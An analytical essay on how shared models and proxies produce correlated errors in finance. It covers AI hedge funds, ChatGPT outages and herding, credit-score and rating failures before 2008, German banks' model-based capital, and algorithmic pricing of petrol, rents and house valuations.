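*The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* identifies AI-driven hedge funds from regulatory disclosures, job-market data and descriptions of their strategies. It finds that their returns move together less than other hedge funds' returns do. The average correlation between two AI funds was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for funds without AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Under the earlier formula for shared errors, 100 equally volatile AI funds would be equivalent to about 32 independent funds, while 100 equally volatile funds without AI would be equivalent to seven or eight.

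The comparison is between funds in the same broad strategy category, but funds choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do are concentrated in strategies that trade easily sold assets across many markets. Their low correlation may partly reflect less dependence on the general direction of share prices rather than more varied ideas. Returns in calm months can also hide shared positions that become visible only when one fund has to sell, as seems to have happened to the quantitative funds in August 2007. Comparing holdings directly would help, but the quarterly holdings that large managers publish in the US leave out short positions and most futures.

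AI funds initially earned more than other hedge funds, but this advantage shrank, even for early adopters. That could mean rivals had started to use the same signals. Ren and colleagues cite a similar result for language models, whose readings of headlines became less accurate at predicting the next day's share returns as use of the models spread. We would expect both declines if trading on an indicator reduces its value, but markets also changed in many other ways over the same years.

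Most of the growth that the hedge-fund study covers predates chatbots. *Generative AI and Asset Management* proposes measuring how much investment companies rely on generative AI by how well a language model's predictions explain changes in their holdings. However, a skilled analyst who reached the same conclusions unaided would look like an AI user by this measure. ESMA's *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025) found that few funds advertise their use of AI and that managers mostly use language models to support human decisions. Researchers who rely on fund descriptions will therefore miss much of this use.

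### When ChatGPT stops working

ChatGPT outages briefly remove a tool that many investors share. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes a study by Cheng Qiang, Lin Pengkai and Zhao Yue of eight outages during American trading hours in 2023. Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level. The drop came about half an hour after an outage began, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to analyse information rather than to place orders. The drop was larger among institutions than individuals.

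In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) used 21 ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024 to examine whether ChatGPT makes investors act alike. The study compared each outage with the same time of day on the five previous trading days.

| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Number of trades by individual investors | −6.3% |
| Variation in five-minute returns explained by the strongest common pattern within an industry | from 20.8% to 14.1% |
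| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Market-wide volatility | −27.5% |

Xiaoxue He calls the effect "GenAI-induced herding", but in the proposed mechanism users receive similar answers and don't need to watch each other trade. The effect is therefore monoculture, a common response to a shared source.

The fall in market-wide volatility is surprisingly large for a 6% drop in individuals' trades, even if institutions also traded less. Part of it may come from the comparison days. The outage of 20 March 2023 made up almost a tenth of all outage time, and its comparison days were in the previous week, just after Silicon Valley Bank had failed, when bank shares were very volatile. To check the fall in trading, the study drops outages that coincided with major economic announcements, but that doesn't remove turbulent comparison days. The evidence on orders is also weaker than that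 on prices. During outages, individuals' buying and selling followed a common pattern less closely within industries, but the change across the whole market was not statistically significant.

Cheng and colleagues also found smaller price swings during ChatGPT outages, but they think this was because fewer well-informed investors were trading, whereas Xiaoxue He thinks there was less overreaction. A price move based on good information should last, while an overreaction should reverse. When ChatGPT was working, heavy selling by individuals preceded price falls that reversed within three days. This pattern was weaker during outages, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level, and there was no such reversal after buying.

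Both explanations could be partly right. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which language models bring more information into trading but also make traders' errors more alike. In this model, prices become more accurate as use spreads, up to a point, and then less accurate. The paper's data from ChatGPT outages suggest that prices absorb information more slowly when ChatGPT is unavailable.

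Outages are also a weak test because an investor who waits an hour for ChatGPT to come back has only postponed a trade, which doesn't show how they would trade if chatbots didn't exist. Others may switch to a rival service, which would make the measured effects too small. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 was a longer interruption. Xiaoxue He cites a study by Even-Tov and colleagues that found investors' holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile during the ban. This suggests that chatbots help people diversify, but if everyone diversifies on the same advice, their portfolios may become more alike.

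*How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses data from an AI service to examine the answers investors receive. Differences between users explained most of the variation in the answers' attributes, which is some evidence against the idea that everyone gets the same advice. The average tone of the answers was still correlated with share returns on the same day, but news could have caused both.

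*ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) reports that individuals' trades around companies' earnings calls have come to resemble institutions' trades since ChatGPT's release. The study compares the periods before and after the release, and much else changed between them.

### The missing data on live agents

None of these studies follows language-model agents that trade for many different owners. In a November 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues found no study that applied standard herding measures to live trading by such agents.

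The herding measure of Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny starts with the proportion of a share's traders who are buying. Suppose half of all traders in the market are buyers, but 16 of the 20 agents trading one share buy it. The proportion is 80%, which is 30 percentage points above the market's. If the 20 agents acted independently, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 9 points. Subtracting this gives a measure of about 21 points. The measure detects correlated behaviour of any kind, including a common response to the same report, even if no agent copies another.

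To tell whether agents are copying one another or responding separately to the same information, a researcher would need the exact time of every trade, each agent's positions, model version and instructions, and everything it had read. The records would need to cover many firms, because one firm's agents probably share a design. Similar records for people and fixed-rule programs trading the same assets would show whether the agents were unusually alike.

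Model updates could serve as natural experiments. When a supplier replaces a model, the agents that use it change on a known date, while agents on other models don't. If only the first group starts to trade more alike, the new model is the likely reason, provided the owners didn't change the instructions at the same time. A researcher could also give an agent's recorded inputs to a different model and see whether it makes the same trade. Each test would need several runs, because in one study that Ren and colleagues cite, leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time.

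Public trading contests already provide some of these records. In one, Alpha Arena, six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money. Ren and colleagues suggest applying the herding measures to such contests because researchers can confirm the trades in public blockchain records. But six agents are too few to represent a market, and their trades are probably too small to show how much a large group of agents would move prices.

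## Lending records on credit scores, ratings and bank risk models

Researchers have millions of loan records but few records of trading by AI agents. Anyone with the loan data can compare a borrower's score with whether the borrower later repaid or defaulted. The most useful records cover American mortgages from before the 2008 financial crisis and German company loans from after banks there began using their own risk models to set capital.

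### What a score replaces

In the late 1800s, American credit scoring sorted borrowers by moral character as well as finances. Statistical estimates of risk later took over, according to *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya. The FICO score, the best-known American score, lets distant lenders assess borrowers they have never met. It runs from 300 to 850, and its formula uses records such as missed payments and unpaid balances.

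A loan officer who meets the borrower may learn things that the score leaves out. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives job security and large upcoming expenses as examples. Economists call this soft information. Hard information, such as a score, fits in a database, and a buyer of the loan can check it.

Borrowers with higher scores pay less interest. A lender that sells its loans gets a better price if the borrowers' scores are high, and a bank that keeps its loans may need less capital if its own risk estimates are low. The theory of manipulable scores is mostly about borrowers, but in the best-documented failures, lenders, banks and issuers of securities had the most to gain.

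### Default models from before the securitisation boom

Securitisation means pooling loans and selling investors securities that pay out as the borrowers repay. A lender that keeps a mortgage loses money if the borrower defaults. If it sells the mortgage within weeks, most of the loss falls on investors. They see the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value, but not what the loan officer heard. The lender then has little reason to collect that kind of soft information.

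Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied securitised subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records) from 1997 to 2006. As securitisation grew, lenders favoured borrowers who looked good on the characteristics investors could see, even when other facts counted against them. The interest rate on a loan became a worse predictor of default, presumably because it no longer reflected soft information, such as what a loan officer knew about the borrower. A model fitted to loans from the years of low securitisation underpredicted defaults on later loans, especially among borrowers for whom soft information mattered most.

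A model based on credit scores can start to underestimate defaults even if no one games the score. Suppose 100 applicants all score 600. Eighty have steady jobs and a 5% chance of default, and the other 20 have shaky jobs and a 50% chance. A lender that keeps its loans checks their jobs and rejects the 20, so its records show that 5% of borrowers with a score of 600 default. Once it can sell the loans, it stops checking and lends to everyone, and 14% default. A model fitted to the old records still predicts 5%. The relationship between score and default depended on the lender's screening, the kind of dependence Lucas warned about.

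An and colleagues (2012) fitted a default model to fixed-rate subprime mortgages from 2003, and its forecasts for loans made in 2006 were about 40% too low. House prices began to fall soon after those loans were made, so weaker screening doesn't explain all of the shortfall. Default models have also failed in a period with almost no private securitisation. The pattern of errors that Rajan and colleagues found is better evidence of weaker screening than the overall size of the errors, because a general fall in house prices would not obviously cause the largest errors where soft information matters most. Their study establishes proxy failure and suggests that it was so widespread because every lender that sold its loans had the same reason to stop gathering soft information. It doesn't measure the resulting harm to the financial system.

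### The dispute over the 620 cutoff

The number of American mortgages jumps at a FICO score of 620, although a borrower with 621 is nearly identical to one with 619. The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis* traces this to the 1990s, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, published research linking about half of all defaults to scores below 620. Borrowers just above the cutoff defaulted more often than those just below it, even though higher scores are supposed to indicate lower risk.

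*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) attributes this to securitisation. In this account, investors were more willing to buy loans with scores above 620, so lenders expected to sell those loans and checked the borrowers less carefully. This would be unusually clean evidence, because borrowers scoring 619 and 621 are otherwise almost identical.

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and moral hazard*, object that the cutoff came from guidelines for the lenders themselves. A lender might follow a rule to examine anyone below 620 more closely whether or not it planned to sell the loan. They found that screening changed at the cutoff even where the chance of securitisation did not, and concluded that the jump in defaults provides no evidence about the effect of securitisation. The four economists replied that this analysis wrongly combined loans sold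 to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with loans sold to private investors, and that the rule applied only to loans with little proof of income.

In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig later compared securitised loans with loans that banks had kept. They found that securitisation affected screening in the subprime market for loans with little documentation, and on characteristics that investors did not see. That narrower claim fits Rajan and colleagues' results and seems plausible, but the cutoff alone is weak support for it.

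Both accounts of the cutoff involve proxy failure, though. Whether lenders were thinking of investors or following a guideline, they screened borrowers above 620 less closely. So at the cutoff, where lenders relied on the score most, a loan to someone with 621 was riskier than one to someone with 619, even though a higher score is supposed to indicate lower risk.

### Securities designed with the rating software

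Issuers of securities divide a pool of loans into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top tranche loses money only after the ones below it are worthless. Rating agencies grade each tranche, with AAA as the highest grade. Investors pay more for AAA securities, so issuers want the AAA tranche to be as large as possible.

Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings*, studied 3,912 tranches backed by pools of corporate loans. Issuers could use a rating agency's software to test a design before asking for a rating. Suppose the software gives AAA to a tranche that survives losses of 20% of the pool. An issuer will make the tranche exactly 80% of the pool, the largest size that qualifies, because the AAA rating is valuable. The issuer can also replace loans with riskier, higher-paying ones that the software treats as equally safe.

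This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, with the formula fully disclosed, as in the later weeks of the Kenyan experiment. An issuer that tries hundreds of pools and keeps the most profitable one that passes will tend to pick a pool that the software overrates, even if nobody knows where the software is wrong. The resulting securities were also very similar, so an error in the software affected many of them at once.

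Ratings fell most sharply for a related product, built from mortgage-backed and similar securities. *The Credit Rating Crisis*, by Benmelech and Dlugosz, reports over 2,000 downgrades of structured securities in November 2007 alone. Five hundred tranches fell by more than ten grades, and more than 11,000 of the downgrades in the crisis affected securities rated AAA.

Issuers may have shopped for the most generous agency. Tranches rated only by Standard & Poor's were more likely to be downgraded later than tranches rated only by Moody's or Fitch. But more than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, so shopping probably explains a limited part of the collapse. Benmelech and Dlugosz give more weight to models that failed to account for many borrowers defaulting together in a bad economy, although they call their evidence anecdotal.

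### Why pooling could not remove the error

Suppose a pool contains 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and the AAA tranche loses money only if more than 15 default. If the defaults are independent, the tranche has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of losing money.

Now suppose defaults depend on house prices. Prices have a 90% chance of holding up, in which case each borrower has a 3% chance of defaulting, and a 10% chance of falling, in which case each borrower has a 23% chance. The average chance of default is still 5%, so the estimate for each mortgage is correct. But if prices fall, more than 15 borrowers will almost certainly default, so the chance that the AAA tranche loses money is nearly 1 in 10.

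Increasing the pool to 10,000 mortgages with the same 15% limit slightly raises the chance that the tranche takes losses, to almost exactly 10%, because good luck with individual borrowers can no longer protect it. This remaining risk corresponds to the part of the earlier formula for shared errors that does not shrink as more agents join.

Pooling the riskier tranches of many such pools and dividing them again makes the error worse. If house prices fall, those tranches fail together, but analysts using a model that treats them as independent will rate most of the new security as safe. Benmelech and Dlugosz likewise argue that repeated use of rating models compounded the mistakes in them.

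In lending records, ratings are the clearest case of proxy failure and system-wide harm occurring together. Investors in many countries had relied on three agencies' grades, which failed within months of each other. The crisis then stopped new securities backed by corporate loans from being issued, and companies that depended on this market could no longer borrow there, although their loans had nothing to do with houses. The studies do not separate the damage done by bad ratings from that done by falling house prices and bank debt, which would have caused heavy losses even with accurate grades.

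### German banks that set capital by their own models

Regulators require banks to fund part of each loan with their owners' capital, which absorbs losses. Under Basel I, an international agreement of 1988, the requirement depended only on a loan's broad category. A bank could therefore earn more by lending to the riskiest borrowers in a category, without needing more capital. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks with approved models calculate the requirement from their own estimates of each borrower's chance of default within a year.

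Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, checked these estimates against the German central bank's register of large loans. Of 1,603 banks, the 45 that adopted the models made about half of the loans. These 45 banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, as supervisors approved each model. Meanwhile, they also estimated default risk for loans still under the standard approach, where the estimates did not affect capital requirements. The table shows averages for the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012.

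| Loans | Estimated default rate | Actual default rate | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate affects capital | 1.76% | 2.59% | 8.8% |
| Estimate does not affect capital | 2.62% | 2.17% | 7.9% |

The two groups might contain different kinds of firm, so the researchers also compared banks' estimates of default risk for the same firm in the same year. A German firm that defaults on one loan usually defaults on all of them, so every bank should arrive at a similar estimate. Estimates that affected a bank's capital requirement were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not.

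Under the capital formula, a small reduction in the estimated default rate lowers required capital most when the estimate is already low, which is where the estimates were worst. For the safest-looking quarter of loans, banks estimated a default rate of 0.06%, while the actual rate was 0.53%. Using the actual rate would have raised the required capital for €100 of unsecured lending from €1.90 to €6.10. For the riskiest-looking quarter, it would have raised it from €13.50 to €14.30. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates for the same firm in the same year. Altogether, using actual default rates would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

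The models that affected capital were slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. So the indicator still ranked borrowers well, but it no longer tracked the level of risk, which determines how much capital a bank needs. A supervisor who tested only the ranking would have missed this problem.

The gap came from new loans. Banks do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans when a model came into force, a change supervisors would have noticed. Estimates were too low by a larger margin for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left out unfavourable soft information, but stress that they are not alleging fraud.

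A more innocent explanation resembles the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Suppose three banks estimate a firm's chance of default at 1%, 2% and 3%, and the true chance is 2%. The bank with the lowest estimate offers the lowest interest rate and wins the business, so the register records 1%. If this were the explanation, loans with low estimates should also have had low interest rates, but they had higher ones, even for the same firm in the same year. This suggests that the banks knew about the risk. The interest rates are less certain than the rest of the data, because the researchers had to infer them and could do so for only a small subset of loans.

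The mismatch between required capital and actual losses was larger under the version of the rules that gave banks more discretion. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that rigid rules stopped banks from correcting their models.

This is strong evidence of proxy failure and supports Danielsson's claim that risk models break down when regulators use them. The evidence of system-wide harm is only indirect. The 45 banks had less capital to absorb losses than regulators intended and expanded their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, so a shock could have done more damage. The study does not show that a bank failed or a crisis deepened as a result.

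### A floor under model-based capital

In 2017 regulators agreed changes to Basel III, the successor to Basel II, that limit how far models can reduce required capital. An input floor sets a minimum estimated chance of default, which is 0.05% for company loans. An output floor keeps a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine its required capital, at or above 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. The European Union began phasing in the output floor in 2025.

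A floor works even when supervisors can't tell that an estimate is too low. This matters most for the loans that look safest, because so few of them default. A bank with 100 loans like those in the safest German quarter would see only about one default every two years, even at the true rate of 0.53%. Supervisors also had to check hundreds of models, one at a time, and could not see the interest rates.

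The input floor would have changed little in Germany, since the average estimate in the safest quarter was already slightly above 0.05%. The output floor would have mattered more. The study's figures imply that banks needed about €46 billion of capital under their models for the unsecured part of the loans, compared with about €80 billion at the standard 8%. A floor of 72.5% would have raised the requirement to about €58 billion, closing roughly a third of the €34.7 billion gap. This is a rough guide because the real floor applies to each bank's total, which includes other assets.

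The main objection to an output floor is that it makes capital requirements less sensitive to risk. Suppose a bank's model requires €2 of capital for a safe €100 loan and €9 for a risky one, while the standard approach requires €8 for either. When the floor binds, each additional loan of either kind adds €5.80 to required capital, which is 72.5% of the standard €8. The bank can then earn more by replacing safe loans with risky ones, which is the problem model-based rules were supposed to solve. A binding floor also gives many banks the same reason to prefer the same loans.

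Both arguments are right about incentives, and which matters more depends on how badly banks would understate risk without a floor. Behn and colleagues favour limits on banks' discretion and doubt that models run by supervisors would do better, because banks would adapt to those too. But they don't weigh the harm from too little capital against the benefits of extra lending and better-targeted requirements. Their results support having a floor but don't show how high it should be.

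### Lenders that share a score or a model

American mortgage lenders depend heavily on two automated systems, Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) examines 24.4 million mortgage decisions by 4,487 lenders in six large states from 2019 to 2023. The two systems evaluated between 77.7% and 90.0% of the automated decisions each year. Of the 2,376 lenders that used automated systems, just over half sent more than 90% of their decisions through a single system. These figures show monoculture but not harm from it, because the study did not observe the lenders failing together.

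When lenders share a system, applying to a second lender is a weaker safeguard for applicants, as in the earlier example of two lenders that use the same score. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) therefore proposes judging a group of models by how often they all fail the same person, as well as by each model's accuracy.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture makes it more likely that every lender will reject the same people. The doubt is reasonable because lenders that use separate models are rarely independent. Three models trained on the same credit records would still share many errors, and one shared model might be accurate enough to reject fewer good applicants in total.

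When every lender underestimates the risk of the same group, that group can borrow from all of them, and the losses arrive together. This is more dangerous for lenders than all rejecting the same group. Human judgement may provide some protection. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2026) proposes that many car lenders keep human underwriters because models perform badly during shocks that were absent from their training data.

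Lenders that buy AI models from different companies may still make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77. At that level, no number of models would count as more than about 1.3 independent ones. The models were answering questions from a public forecasting site, and errors in predicting whether borrowers will repay could be more or less correlated. *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026) finds that different models do not guarantee different decisions, and that the order of options in a shared menu changes how much debt language-model borrowers take on.

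A direct measure of correlated credit errors would help. Kohli, Sahoo and Sahoo (2026) report a normalised index of this kind, calibrated for credit decisions but not for financial markets. Their formula may differ, but a simple example shows the general idea. Suppose two lenders each misjudge 10% of applicants. If their errors are independent, both will misjudge the same applicant 1% of the time. If their errors are identical, this will happen 10% of the time. An observed rate of 5.5% is halfway between, so an index running from 0 to 1 would be 0.5. Such an index measures only how alike the errors are, so assessing the risk of a crisis would also require data on the size of the loans and the lenders' capital.

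Wrong rejections are the hardest errors to count, because a lender never learns whether someone it turned away would have repaid. If all lenders reject the same people, none of them can find out. Researchers can partly solve this by checking whether rejected mortgage applicants later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. By this measure, VantageScore 3.0, a widely used American credit score, predicts default 7% to 9% less well for low-income and minority applicants than for others, and this weakness affects every lender that relies on the score.

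## Records of pricing algorithms for rents, fuel and houses

Sellers get quicker feedback than lenders, because a landlord or petrol station soon finds out whether customers accept a price. Their response also depends on rivals' prices, and software now sets many of those too.

Programs that set petrol prices use the prices at nearby stations. According to the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, rent-setting programs use occupancy, lease renewals, discounts and the rents charged by the software supplier's other customers. Programs that value houses use recent sales. A price set by one firm can therefore become an input to another firm's program. In 2011 one bookseller's program on Amazon priced a biology book at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival's program charged 1.27 times the first seller's price. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and one copy reached over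 $23 million before one of the sellers cut its price. Nobody bought the book at that price, but researchers have studied petrol prices, rents and house prices that people did pay.

### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public list shows which stations bought it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred adoption from price data. They looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. A station that began responding to rivals' price changes within minutes had probably installed software. Most of the abrupt changes they found came around the time the software spread, which supports the method.

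A station might adopt software because competition nearby was already changing, and its margin (the price minus the cost of the fuel) might have risen anyway. To avoid this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from its brand's adoption elsewhere, since a decision at headquarters shouldn't depend on competition near one station. The method works only if headquarters didn't change something else that affected margins at the same time.

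Fuel stations with no local rival earned no more after adopting pricing software. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it but rose by 28% if both did, according to the 2020 version of the study by Assad and colleagues. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would be just over 2 cents. If the software had only helped stations judge demand better, those without rivals should have gained too.

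Fast responses alone could raise prices. A station that cuts its price gains customers only until its rival matches the cut, so cutting is hardly worthwhile if the rival responds in five minutes instead of a day. But margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. The delay is consistent with programs gradually learning not to undercut each other, as Q-learning programs do in simulations, although staff could also have adjusted the settings during that year. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, conclude that adoption "may have softened competition".

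German law requires the stations to report price changes to a public agency almost immediately, and anyone can look them up, so the stations did not need to share private data for this to happen.

### How software recommends rents

RealPage, a Texas company, is the main American supplier of rent-setting software. Its program YieldStar, later replaced by AI Revenue Management, recommends a rent for each type of flat and length of lease. In 2017 RealPage bought its largest competitor, Lease Rent Options (LRO), but kept running it separately.

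RealPage has not published its formula. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) quotes the company's description of the program, which uses "aggregated, anonymized rent data" to estimate how sensitive tenants are to rent. RealPage says that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than a competitor's rents, and that landlords may follow, change or ignore a recommendation. Managers reportedly accept 80 to 90% of recommendations.

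The rent a program recommends depends on whether it estimates the tenants lost by one landlord or by all the landlords who use it. Suppose a flat costs its landlord $1,200 a month to let, and a 1% increase in rent drives away 4% of tenants. The most profitable rent for that landlord is $1,600. Now suppose one in twenty of the departing tenants moves to another building that uses the same program. Together, the landlords using the program lose only 3.8% of tenants when they raise rents by 1%, and the rent that maximizes their joint profit is about $1,629. A program could recommend either figure without any landlord speaking to another.

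### Better forecasts or less competition

Calder-Wang and Kim collected the dates when management companies adopted rent-pricing software and matched them with annual rents and occupancy for American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. By 2019 about a quarter of the buildings in their data used such software, including those run by the 20 largest management companies.

In a recession, software that responds quickly to demand should lower rents and fill flats, while coordination between landlords should keep rents up and leave more flats empty. During the recession of 2008–10, buildings that used the software charged less than similar buildings nearby and had fewer vacancies, which is good evidence that it made rents more responsive. In the recovery of 2014–16, they charged more and had more vacancies, as expected under either explanation.

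Calder-Wang and Kim compared rents and occupancy across neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same pricing program, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Strong local demand would have raised both. The share of buildings using the other main program had no significant effect. Rising costs could also produce this pattern if they rose most where the program was common.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how tenants in ten cities choose between buildings. They then worked out what each landlord's costs must have been if it was maximizing its own profit, and what they must have been if users of the same program were maximizing their joint profit. Under the correct assumption, these costs should be unrelated to factors such as the number of similar buildings nearby. For 2009 to 2017, the joint-profit assumption fitted significantly better for users of YieldStar and for users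 of LRO, but they found no significant coordination between the two groups. The test shows only which assumption fits better, and both could be wrong.

The two models differed by about $25 a month per flat in 2019. For the 4.2 million flats that used the software, that is about $105 million a month, or $1.25 billion a year, although the paper gives the annual figure as $1.5 billion. The effect per flat is small because 79% of tenants who leave one of these buildings choose a home outside the group of large buildings in the data. A nearly full building also has little room for a neighbour's departing tenants, so landlords gain less from not competing for them.

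Government economists used a cruder method in the White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). They estimated that nearly a quarter of flats in apartment buildings used RealPage's pricing. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) assumes that tenants' sensitivity to rent falls linearly as more buildings coordinate, from 4.79 when each building sets its rent alone to 1.93 when all coordinate. If a quarter of flats use the pricing, the standard markup formula implies that their rents are about 5% higher, or nearly $80 on a rent of $1,600. Those sensitivities came from a 2024 draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. With the revised values, 3.26 and 1.30, the same method gives an increase of more than 8%. The $25 estimate is more credible because it uses evidence on which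 buildings tenants treat as substitutes, but it still depends on the model of how tenants choose.

### Shared data and shared code

Landlords who use the same program may share private data, a formula, or both. Sharing private data can change rents without collusion. A landlord who learns from other buildings' leases that demand is weak may cut the rent sooner, or may raise it if demand is strong. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, propose a way to separate the effects of information sharing from those of collusion. They work out the range of rents that landlords could choose independently, whatever information they shared. Landlords would charge more than that only if they expected retaliation for charging less.

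A shared formula could raise rents even if each landlord's data stayed private. Suppose a building loses 4% of its tenants if it alone raises its rent by 1%, but only 1.5% if all its neighbours do the same. If a program makes similar recommendations to all of them, their rents will often rise together, and the program will underestimate from each building's records how many tenants it would lose by raising its rent alone. The program will then recommend higher rents, although nobody designed it to coordinate. Calder-Wang and Kim list this kind of mistake among the possible causes of their result, along with programs that learn to coordinate and a formula written to maximize joint profit.

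According to the US Justice Department's complaint, LRO needed less private data from competitors than RealPage's own programs did. Calder-Wang and Kim's test nevertheless favours the view that LRO's users also priced for joint profit. This is partial evidence that pooled private data isn't the whole explanation. German petrol stations are further evidence, because their pricing programs could rely on public prices.

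The economist Joseph Harrington argues that a software supplier should want to recommend competitive rents, since landlords might not buy a program that overprices their flats. But if the program raises profits more as more landlords join, they have a reason to keep using it. *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* (Terziev and Gulker, 2026) argues that whether such software helps or harms tenants depends on its data and its goals. That fits the evidence, though a supplier's stated goal is a poor guide to the software's effects if similar recommendations can accidentally distort its estimates.

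### American cases and laws

Renters began to sue RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The federal court in Tennessee chose a test that weighs a practice's actual harm to competition, rather than treating the case as ordinary price-fixing, which is illegal whatever its effects. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the court did so because the landlords had started using the software at different times, did not communicate directly, kept some control over rents and were not forced to comply.

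In October 2026 the court approved settlements of nearly $360 million for tenants who rented between October 2018 and November 2025 in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software. If the extra rent had been $25 a month throughout that period for all 4.2 million flats, the fund would cover about 4% of the total. The defendants deny wrongdoing. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the court has not decided who is right.

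The Justice Department sued RealPage separately in 2024 and proposed a settlement with no monetary penalty in November 2025. According to Real Estate News (2025), the main terms would require RealPage to stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents, stop training its models on active leases, build no geographic model narrower than a state, and remove or redesign features that limit rent cuts. CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software* adds that a monitor would check compliance and that RealPage admitted no wrongdoing.

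Most of these terms concern data. They should make it harder for a program to respond to a neighbour's latest rents, but landlords can still use the same formula, so the settlement may not remove all the effect that Calder-Wang and Kim found. The limit on features that hinder rent cuts applies to the code. If those features kept rents up when demand fell, removing them would help tenants even where landlords shared no data.

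State cases continue. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that five attorneys general may seek fines and court orders but not compensation for residents, because the renters' settlements already cover those claims. Another group of states is arguing in North Carolina that the federal settlement does not end their claims. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge in the District of Columbia has cancelled the March 2027 trial date.

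Some states have also passed new laws. Since January 2026, California has banned firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy and from pressuring other firms to adopt the algorithm's prices. New York went further by barring landlords from setting rents based on recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function", but a federal judge temporarily blocked that provision on 29 September 2026. Devlin (2026) explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that the judge treated a recommended rent as commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects, but called the decision a "close call". New York has asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request. If the judge's reasoning stands, states may find it easier to restrict the data that go into a program than the prices it recommends.

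### House valuations that influence sales

The property website Zillow publishes an estimated value, the Zestimate, for most homes in the United States. Sellers and buyers look at it before they agree on a price, and the sale then becomes data for later estimates, the same kind of loop as in performative prediction.

Suppose a house is worth $300,000 but its estimate is $330,000. If the sale price ends up 30% of the way from the true value to the estimate, the house sells for $309,000. If the model then uses that price to value an identical house next door, its error falls from $30,000 to $9,000. After another sale, it falls to $2,700. If sale prices instead end up 90% of the way to the estimate, the error is still almost $22,000 after three sales.

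Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, model a website that judges the accuracy of its house price estimates by comparing them with sale prices, which the estimates have influenced. For example, an estimate that is $30,000 too high appears to be wrong by $21,000 if the sale price moves 30% of the way towards it, and by only $3,000 if the price moves 90% of the way. The estimates therefore look more accurate as people rely on them more, which may persuade people to rely on them even more. Malik and Manzoor show that sale prices could eventually lose their connection with what buyers would otherwise have paid, leaving some sellers worse off than without the estimates. They check parts of the model against Zillow data, but the extreme outcome is a theoretical result.

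The best direct evidence, from Fu, Jin and Liu's *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, is reassuring. When Zillow changes its algorithm, its estimates move for reasons unrelated to the houses, and the paper uses these changes to measure how people respond. Asking prices and sale prices both followed the estimates, and Zillow quickly updated its estimates for similar homes after a listing or sale. But each effect was less than one for one, so disturbances soon faded in the paper's simulations. The main doubt is whether this will last, because Malik and Manzoor argue that reliance grows over time.

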